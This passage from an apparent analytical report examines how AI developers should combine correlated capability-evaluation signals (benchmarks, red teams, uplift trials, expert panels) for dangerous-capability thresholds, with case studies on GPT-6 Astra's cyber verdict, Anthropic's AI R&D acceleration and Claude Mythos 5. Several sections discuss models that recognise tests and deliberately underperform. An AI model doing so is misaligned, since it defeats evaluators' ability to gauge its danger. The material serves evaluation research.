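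In the hypothetical case, most of the apparent conflict between the signals came from treating them as measures of the same thing. The developer's 0.85 for the benchmarks would be reasonable as the probability that the model knows more virology than specialists do, but the threshold concerns what people can do with the model's help. After reading about the 2025 trial, the developer might lower that figure to 0.50 and use the more cautious 0.25 instead of 0.10 for the uplift study. With these conversions, the signals would range from 0.25 to 0.50 instead of from 0.10 to 0.85, and their mean would fall from 0.41 to 0.36.

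### When a necessary condition fails

Conversion isn't enough if one signal measures something that the danger can't do without. Suppose a model can cross the threshold only if it gives correct advice on a certain step, and call this condition N. The model can't be more likely to cross the threshold than to meet the condition, so

P(C) ≤ P(N)

If a thorough test puts P(N) at 0.05 and three other signals each suggest a 0.60 probability of crossing, the mean of the four is 0.46. But crossing requires N, so if the 0.05 is right, the probability of crossing can't be higher than 0.05. A weighted average would also be too high unless P(N) got all the weight. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps avoids this mistake, because the product can't exceed the probability of any step.

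A developer who prefers to average can average the signals that bear on the threshold as a whole and cap the result at P(N). In this example the result would be 0.05, which is still above the earlier 2% cut-off, so the developer would need even stronger evidence that the model fails before it could skip the safeguards.

The cap applies only if the test really shows failure. In the 2025 trial, four novices did the work with a language model, so the trial doesn't show that novices are unable to. The researchers detected little benefit from the models, with a wide margin of error. This is weak evidence that the models help, but a developer who treated it as a failed condition would be wrongly taking it as strong evidence that they can't.

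When an ability is necessary for a model to be dangerous, failing a test of it can be much more informative than passing. Anthropic considers it necessary for CB-1 that a model can combine published research and give the kind of guidance a typical expert could give. VCT tests part of that ability. Suppose 95% of dangerous models score above virologists on VCT, but so do 80% of harmless ones. A score above the virologists multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.2, while a score below them divides the odds by four. Starting from a probability of 0.50, the high score raises it to 0.54 and the low score cuts it to 0.20. If a developer adds up standardised scores, this difference is lost, because a result ten points above the virologists counts as much as one ten points below.

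## Whether the signals' errors move together

A developer who converts every result into a probability that the model has crossed the threshold can still count the same mistake four times, for instance if the model held back in every test. How much evidence the four signals provide together therefore depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

### The effective number of signals

Suppose a developer has n signals that each estimate the same quantity without bias. Each signal's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. If r isn't negative, we can split each error into a part common to all the signals, with variance r·s², and a part specific to that signal, with variance (1 − r)·s².

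Averaging doesn't reduce the common part, because every signal contains the same amount of it. The individual parts partly cancel, and their average has variance (1 − r)·s²/n. The average of the signals therefore has an error variance of

V = s²·(r + (1 − r)/n)

Independent signals would do better, since the average of m of them has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of signals*:

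m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

When the correlation between signals' errors is 0.6, four signals are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. As more signals are added, the equivalent number of independent signals approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a thousand such signals are equivalent to no more than 1.7 independent ones.

| Error correlation | 2 signals | 4 signals | 10 signals | Upper limit |
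|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived these limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and called them "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described an additional correlated expert's contribution as "usually very little".

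Some pairs of signals will be more correlated than others. If the signals' errors are about the same size, the formula for V still holds for a simple average, with r as the average correlation over all pairs. In the hypothetical case, the panel has read the other three results, so the developer might guess a correlation of 0.7 between the panel and each of them. The developer might also guess 0.7 between the benchmarks and the red team, because both examine what the model produces, and 0.4 between the uplift study and each of those two. These six guesses average 0.6.

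A bias that all the signals share is worse than a correlation, because it adds to the error without showing up in r. If every signal is too low by b on average, the expected squared error of their average is b² + V. With s = 1 and b = 0.5, this error is 0.50 for four independent signals and 0.26 for a hundred, and adding more signals can't bring it below 0.25. Correlations measure how errors vary around their own average, so a developer could find that its signals' past errors were uncorrelated and still miss a shared bias.

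### When the best weight is negative

Equal weights are best when the signals are equally good and every pair has equally correlated errors. If one signal is clearly worse and its errors closely follow those of a better one, the best weight on the worse signal can be negative.

If the errors of the two forecasts in the earlier table, typically 1 and 1.5, had a correlation of 0.9, the two-forecast formula would give a weight of 1.64 to the better forecast and −0.64 to the worse one. If the better forecast is 60 and the worse one is 70, the best estimate is about 54, which is lower than both because, as in the earlier example, both are probably too high. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains that the worse forecast is still useful because its distance from the better one helps show how much to correct the better one.

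But such weights are very sensitive to the correlation. At 0.8 the best estimate would be about 58, and at 0.95 it would be about 49. If the developer assumed a correlation of 0.9 and the real one was 0.6, the combination would have an error variance of 1.71, compared with 1.26 for equal weights and 1.00 for the better forecast alone.

Physicists have the same problem when they combine measurements. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains that negative weights always indicate high correlation, and that physicists must then know the correlation accurately or they may understate their uncertainty. Economists usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that allowing somewhat negative weights can do better, and their method reduced errors in European unemployment forecasts by more than 20% compared with equal weights. But they had a long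 record of forecasts and outcomes to help them choose how negative the weights could be. A developer without such a record should probably set any negative weight to zero.

### Shared causes of error in AI tests

The signals in a capability assessment have several possible sources of error in common.

| Cause | Effect on the estimated danger | Signals directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability elicitation | Too low | Benchmarks, red team, uplift study |
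| Refusals | Too low | Benchmarks, red team, uplift study |
| A model that recognises tests and holds back | Too low | Any test it recognises |
| A snapshot that differs from the released model | Either direction | Every test of that snapshot |
| Leaked test items | Too high | Benchmarks |
| Experts who have seen the benchmark scores | Same direction as the benchmarks' error | Expert panel, sometimes the red team |

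Weak elicitation is especially likely to affect several tests if one team chooses the prompts and tools for all of them. Refusals cause a similar problem and are also a poor guide to what a model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes SPIKE-Bench, a test in which models' refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences they generated.

A *snapshot* is a version of the model saved at one point in its development. If the developer runs all its tests on an early snapshot and then trains the model further, every result may be out of date in the same way. Two versions can differ greatly. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's DNA-order requests, while a later one refused them all.

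Leaked test items raise a model's score because it has seen the questions, or similar ones, in training. If several question sets have leaked, the model's scores on all of them will be too high. Leaks wouldn't directly affect how novices perform in a laboratory, so an uplift study is a useful check. Written tests can also be too reassuring, because some developers train models to forget hazardous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower score afterwards doesn't prove that the capability has gone.

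An independent check is harder to find for a model that recognises tests. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so this doesn't show that the biology results were too low. But if a model held back whenever it recognised a test, further tests that it recognised would repeat the error.

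Three of the six causes in the table make a model look safer than it is, and each can affect several kinds of signal at once. Leaked benchmark items are the only cause that always makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and they directly affect only the benchmarks. A developer should therefore be more suspicious when all four signals are reassuring than when all four are alarming.

### Why experts agree

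Experts often make similar forecasts even when they work separately. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled this mathematically. Each expert in their model forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of the available cues, with some random error. The correlation between the cues had an especially large effect on how strongly the experts' opinions were correlated.

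Suppose two experts on the panel read the same benchmark results and red-team report. One puts 80% of the weight on the benchmarks, and the other puts 80% on the red-team report. If the two signals are uncorrelated and neither expert makes random errors, Broomell and Budescu's formula gives a correlation of 0.47 between the experts' opinions. If the signals have a correlation of 0.6, that figure rises to 0.83, so the experts reach similar conclusions even though they disagree strongly about which evidence matters.

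Measured correlations can be just as high. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

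Part of this agreement may reflect skill, since two perfect forecasters would always agree. But if the errors of a panel's twelve members had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the panel would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent experts.

### Correlations among benchmarks

Researchers have measured correlations among benchmarks much more thoroughly than among other signals. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analysed twelve tests of general ability on 26 chat models and found an average correlation of 0.68. A single general score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

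They also looked at the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions that test hazardous knowledge. The general score's correlation with this knowledge was 0.88 for biological weapons, 0.81 for chemical weapons and 0.86 for cyber attacks. (They report these figures as negative because they count having less of this knowledge as a better result.) A high WMDP score may therefore show little beyond general capability, at least among the models of that time.

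Newer data from Epoch AI show a similar pattern, with a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because these correlations are high. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

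The index also correlates with some measures that are very different from a fixed set of questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between the index and Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users voting on anonymous models' answers. The index correlates less strongly with forecasting ability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models' forecasts of events in simulated worlds, found a correlation of 0.63 at its shortest time horizon.

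*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The analysis covered 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. A single average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional and agentic work. Three underlying factors explained 81%, so the separate scores contain some extra information, although the improvement disappeared with some statistical methods.

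Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 on almost any test, which makes the tests seem more closely related. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the share of common variation due to the main factor fell from 75% to 60%, though the data were too limited to be confident about the size of the drop. Zhu also describes a study by Ryan Kearns in which removing the effect of model size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A developer comparing its new model with others of the same generation should probably expect benchmark scores to correlate less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

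These figures are also correlations between scores, but the formula for the effective number of signals uses correlations between errors, which can be very different. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the model's real danger, a gap between its general ability and its danger that affects every benchmark equally, and noise specific to each benchmark. If the noise makes up 21% of the variance in scores, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79.

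If the gap is always zero, the errors are pure noise and uncorrelated, so twelve benchmarks provide as much evidence as twelve with independent errors. If the gap makes up 20% of the variation, the errors have a correlation of about 0.49, and twelve benchmarks provide only as much evidence as about 1.9 with independent errors. The benchmark scores are equally correlated in both cases, so the developer would need another measure of danger, such as laboratory trials of several models, to tell the cases apart.

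Whether high scores on general benchmarks imply danger also depends on why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations: one underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or companies may work separately on many abilities because their customers want them all. The post finds slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller pattern in the scores, where several Claude models did well on agentic tasks but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed the issue as open. If the second explanation is right, a company could greatly improve a model's biology skills without changing its general score much, so that score would be a poor substitute for biological tests.

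### Correcting the hypothetical case

The earlier calculation with likelihood ratios combined the four signals into a probability of 0.92, from a starting probability of 0.2. It added up all four contributions to the log-odds as if the signals were independent. To correct for correlation, the developer can multiply the average contribution by the effective number of signals instead of by four:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + m × average contribution

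This is exact if the signals are equally informative, their errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, and those errors behave the same way for dangerous and safe models. Otherwise it is an approximation.

The four contributions total 3.83, an average of 0.96. At a correlation of 0.6, m is 1.43, so the signals add 1.43 × 0.96 = 1.37 to the starting log-odds of −1.39. The result is −0.02, a probability of about 0.50.

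| Error correlation | Effective number of signals | Final probability from a start of 0.2 | Final probability from a start of 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the starting probability no longer affects the result, which is the same 0.39 that the developer got earlier by averaging log-odds. Averaging log-odds is therefore one extreme of the method, for completely shared evidence, and adding up the contributions is the other, for completely separate evidence.

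A developer with a cut-off of 0.40 would apply safeguards at almost any correlation if the assessors had started at 0.2, but at no correlation if they had started at 0.5. In this example, finding out where the assessors started is more important than estimating the correlation precisely.

The correlation matters more when all the signals are reassuring. Suppose each of the four assessors starts with a probability of 20% and ends at 10%. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is about 1%, which is below the earlier 2% cut-off, so the developer can release the model without safeguards. At a correlation of 0.6, the combined probability is about 7%. It falls below 2% only if the correlation is less than about 0.1, which would be hard to defend for four tests of the same model.

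Without a record of past errors, the developer has to estimate r by judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which people's direct estimates of a correlation varied less than figures derived from their answers to other questions. Training and experience with the variables both helped somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging correlation estimates from several experts or methods can improve accuracy, although each additional expert or method helps less than the one before. As with weights, the developer should publish the results for other plausible values of r.

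### When the average is too cautious

An average is too cautious when the signals contain separate information, as in the earlier example of two teams. Forecasters often correct for this by *extremising*, which means moving the average closer to 0 or 1.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a coin example to show why the right amount of extremising can't be worked out from the forecasts alone. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one. A forecaster who sees the chosen coin land on heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If two forecasters both say 2/3, the best combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different ones.

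The evidence for extremising comes mainly from forecasts whose outcomes later became known. Satopää and colleagues cite a study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which extremising improved combined forecasts of international events. But they warn that researchers have often chosen the amount of extremising by trial and error, which can fit one set of past forecasts too closely and work badly on others. In their approach, the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

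When m is above 1, the formula with m also moves the average of log-odds away from the starting probability, and moves it further when the signals overlap less. In the coin example, the starting probability is 0.5 and m is 2 for separate flips, so the formula gives 4/5.

Whether to adjust the average up or down depends on the probability the assessors started from. The average in the hypothetical case is 0.39. Many extremising formulas push any average below 0.5 towards 0, which would make this model look safer. That is right if the assessors started at 0.5. If they started at 0.2, an average of 0.39 means the evidence pointed towards danger overall, so the developer should move the figure up.

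A developer also has less reason to extremise than someone forecasting elections or wars. It lacks the past outcomes needed to choose how far to extremise, and its signals share several possible causes of error. Extremising a reassuring average is particularly risky, since weak elicitation, refusals or a model that deliberately underperforms could make several signals too reassuring at once.

### Reducing the correlation

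Lowering the correlation between signals can be much more useful than adding signals. If the developer reduced the average correlation among its four signals from 0.6 to 0.3, the four would be worth 2.1 independent signals. If the average correlation stayed at 0.6, the developer could not reach 2.1 however many tests it added.

The easiest improvement is probably to ask the expert panel for its estimates before its members see the benchmark scores. They could read a description of the model and the threshold, along with evidence that no other signal uses. They would know less this way, so the developer could ask for a second estimate after showing them everything, and use it to check the final verdict without counting it as another signal.

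Blind grading helps for similar reasons. If graders know that a plan came from the group using the model, or that the model did very well on a virology test, they may give the plan a higher score. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends checking their output with programs rather than human or AI graders wherever possible. This also keeps one AI grader from making the same mistakes on several tests.

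Separate teams can prepare the model for different tests, each choosing its own prompts and tools. If one team gets much better results than another, the developer learns that elicitation was weak somewhere. Outside testers who write their own unpublished questions add more independence and make leaked questions less likely. All the teams should still repeat their most important tests on the version the developer plans to release.

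When choosing a new signal, the developer should consider how closely its errors correlate with those of the existing signals, as well as how accurate it is. Broomell and Budescu describe a finding by Robin Hogarth that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is more valuable than adding the most accurate individuals. Suppose the developer has one signal with a typical error of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate signal, at a correlation of 0.8, reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.90. Averaging it instead with a signal whose typical error is 30% larger, but whose correlation is only 0.1, reduces the variance to 0.74. A less accurate laboratory trial could therefore be a better addition than another, more accurate question set.

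Separate teams can't remove an error that comes from the model itself. Suppose one in ten dangerous models would hold back in every test, and the tests would catch all the others without ever flagging a safe model. A developer who starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous and gets only reassuring results would end at about 2.4%. That is still above the 2% cut-off, and more tests of the same kind could not lower it.

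## Whether there are outcomes from which to learn weights

Developers could measure how accurate their signals are, and how correlated the errors are, if they knew which past models were actually dangerous. Performance weighting depends on knowing such outcomes. Economic forecasters learn an outcome every month or quarter, but a developer that judges a model unable to help make a weapon may never learn whether it was right.

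### What could serve as a known answer

The clearest outcome to learn from would be a catastrophe, which the verdict is meant to prevent. Catastrophes are also too rare to learn from. Suppose one method estimates the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another estimates it at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. About 190 such years would be needed to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

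Misuse on a smaller scale is more common, but the record of it is skewed. If a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold and adds filters that work, nobody misuses the model and the decision looks like a false alarm. Only the developer's decisions to clear a model are really tested, and even then a year without misuse may just mean that no capable attacker tried.

A later and better study can serve as the answer, but its own uncertainty then enters the record. Suppose the study leaves the probability that a model had crossed the threshold at 0.5. An earlier forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of

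0.5 × (1 − p)² + 0.5 × p²

This is 0.34 for a forecast of 0.2 and also 0.34 for a forecast of 0.8, so the study can't show which was better.

Forecast questions about something observable, such as the result of next month's trial, can be answered soonest and most clearly, but they are less directly related to the danger.

### A cybersecurity verdict with checkable evidence

Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to check. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or doesn't. The software's maintainers can also confirm whether the flaw was a *zero-day*, one they didn't know about.

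A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in early August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to cross the Critical threshold.

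*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with far less output. During the test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers.

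In assessments led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer it was running on. It combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, describes similar finds, including a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that Astra exploited to run code on the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest.

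So the early tests were right. But OpenAI's August announcement doesn't separate the benchmarks' contribution from the experts', and a perfect score on a test that may have leaked is weak evidence of how well a model will do on new flaws. The case is also nearly useless for learning weights, because the reported signals agreed. A developer that gave 90% of the weight to benchmarks would have reached the same verdict as one that gave them 10%. To learn which weights work better, developers need cases where the signals conflicted and someone later found out which were right.

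Even in cybersecurity, the checks are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, but a failure to find any may be due to weak capability elicitation. The threshold also refers to "many" systems and no human intervention, so whether a model meets it is still partly a matter of judgement after a handful of confirmed finds.

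### A later study of AI research at Anthropic

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

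In a July note, METR (2026) cited an Anthropic system card that put the overall gain "well short of" a doubling. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

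METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its staff saw results for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

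Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---:|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
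| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Rates that would not have surprised the team | About 1.3 to 3 |

All three ranges include 2. METR therefore had good grounds to call the August wording too reassuring, but its study can't establish that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed, so the filing doesn't settle whether the models had crossed it by August either.

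Outsiders can't easily check whether the verdict was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also shows how easy it is to score a signal against the wrong answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra argues that this is consistent with METR's factor of 2 for the overall pace of progress, even though it looks like a huge exaggeration by comparison. Progress also depends on computing power for training, which wasn't growing any faster, so doubling the overall pace would take algorithms that improve two to three times as fast. If researchers'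 labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out. The polls are still weak evidence, but a developer would have to convert their figures to the overall pace of progress before scoring their accuracy.

A verdict can also be right for bad reasons. In February, Anthropic reported that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A developer that learned weights from this outcome alone would trust the survey too much.

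### How expert forecasts have turned out

Biology has no check as clear as a working exploit is in cybersecurity, and good substitutes have appeared only recently. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still described existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. Expert elicitation has given the best opportunity to compare judgements with results.

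*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team, though most of the people surveyed didn't expect models to do so before 2030.

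The forecast about timing was therefore badly wrong, but nobody can score the 1.5% forecast soon enough to be useful. A later survey by the same institute, conducted after o3's release, raises a doubt about the 1.5%, because its median forecast for a similar epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact question differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Still, experts may expect a test result to matter more when they imagine it than after it arrives.

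In the later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Implied ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

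The superforecasters came much closer than the virologists to both success rates. If a developer weighted the two groups by the inverse of their squared error on the success rate with language models, the superforecasters would get about ten times the virologists' weight. But the threshold concerns what a model adds, and the virologists came closer on the ratio between the two success rates. The same rule applied to that ratio would give them about five times the superforecasters' weight. The trial's wide 95% interval for the ratio includes both groups' figures, so chance could easily have decided which group looked better.

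Other forecasts about AI have also missed by a wide margin. In 2025, METR tested whether AI tools helped software developers finish tasks faster. Experts expected the tools to cut the time by 38 to 39%, according to METR's summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, but the developers took 19% longer. Forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

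| Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast of AI's progress or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will a model match a top virology team on a test? | After 2030 | 2025 | Too low |
| How many novices with models will complete the laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| How much time will AI tools save software developers? | 38–39% | They took 19% longer | Too high |
| How much faster will AI progress become? | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times | Too low |

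The two forecasts that were too low were about models' scores (METR's main public estimate also comes from benchmarks), while the two that were too high were about what people achieve with a model's help. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but this one would make sense if experts underestimate how fast scores rise and overestimate how much each rise helps people. A developer that learned only from the virology test would adjust its panel's estimates upwards, which would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial even worse. The developer would need to track its panel's accuracy separately for each kind of question.

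### Too few verdicts

Even with perfect knowledge of the outcomes, a developer would need more verdicts than it is likely to have. Suppose one signal is right about 80% of models and another about 60%, with independent errors. After ten verdicts, the better signal has the better record 78% of the time, the two are tied 12% of the time, and the worse signal is ahead about 10% of the time. The developer needs a little over twenty verdicts for a 90% chance of picking the better signal. Comparing four signals of more similar quality would take many more.

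These figures are valid only if each verdict gives the developer new information. But successive models from one company resemble each other, and the company may test them all with the same flawed method. If nearly all the models were harmless, a signal that was always reassuring would almost always be right, even though it could never detect a dangerous model.

A developer could get more cases by pooling verdicts with other companies, but their thresholds, tests and levels of access would differ. Thresholds can also change within one company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons, so older verdicts on those risks were about somewhat different questions.

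### Why old accuracy may not carry over

A signal's past accuracy is useful only if the signal works the same way on the next model. A benchmark may separate safe models from dangerous ones for a year and then saturate. Red-teamers who could draw out all of an older model's knowledge may fail with a newer one that detects when it is being tested.

Uplift studies can go out of date too, because the method can become less accurate as AI tools become more useful. After its 2025 trial, METR tried to measure the effect of newer tools on software developers. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, so METR thought its new estimate was likely too low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty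 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A developer can give older cases less weight, but this shortens its record. Suppose the latest case counts fully, the one before it counts d times as much, the one before that d² times, and so on. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For an endless record, it gives

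(1 + d) / (1 − d)

If each case counts half as much as the next one, d is 0.5 and the record is worth only three equally weighted cases, however long it gets. If d is 0.8, it is worth nine. To be worth the twenty or so verdicts in the earlier example, the record would need a d of about 0.9, which means a verdict from ten models ago would still count about a third as much as the latest. That is hard to defend when models and tests are changing so fast.

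### Questions with quick answers

Supporters of performance weighting can reply that developers could write seed questions now and have the answers within months, without waiting to see whether verdicts prove right or wrong. For example, they could ask how many of a model's reported zero-days maintainers will confirm within 90 days.

One well-designed laboratory trial can provide many more answers. The novice trial recorded progress on 22 smaller steps as well as the main tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its respondents on 12 questions and resurveyed them three months after the first survey. A developer could therefore collect twenty answers within a year, far sooner than twenty verdicts. Answers from the same trial would be related, though, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers.

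This approach could also help determine how to weight a panel against a benchmark or a red team, which the classical model leaves open. Before a laboratory trial ends, the people who ran the benchmarks, the red team and the panel could each forecast the novices' success rate from their own evidence, without seeing the others' forecasts. All three signals would then have a record on the same question. That record would partly measure people's skill at turning evidence into a forecast, but a developer has to rely on that skill for its verdict anyway.

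Forecasting questions are difficult to write. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

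The outcomes must also separate good forecasters from bad ones. After learning the results of the novice trial, the institute's respondents predicted what would happen if it were repeated with 2026 models. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only one possible result, five successes, falls within that range. One more success would raise the rate by more than a percentage point, so a repeat trial could hardly show which of these forecasters was best. Their predictions for 2030 range more widely, from 8% to 15%, but that outcome would come too late for decisions about current models.

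It is also unclear whether people who predict test results well are better judges of catastrophe. The institute selected the 15 respondents with the best scores, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. This difference is small compared with the disagreement in the full group, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. Nobody yet knows whether the lower figure is more accurate. A developer could still start collecting answers now, and use shrinkage to keep its weights close to equal until the record is long enough to justify larger differences.

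## The five rules applied to Claude Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it had six main signals about the model's ability to help with novel weapons. The signals conflicted, and Anthropic had no record of past accuracy to guide it. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

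The company released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners.

### The six signals

Anthropic describes the studies that bear on CB-2 as follows.

| Signal | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility |
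| Scenario trial | Five teams of three (a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models) planned a catastrophic biological scenario | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
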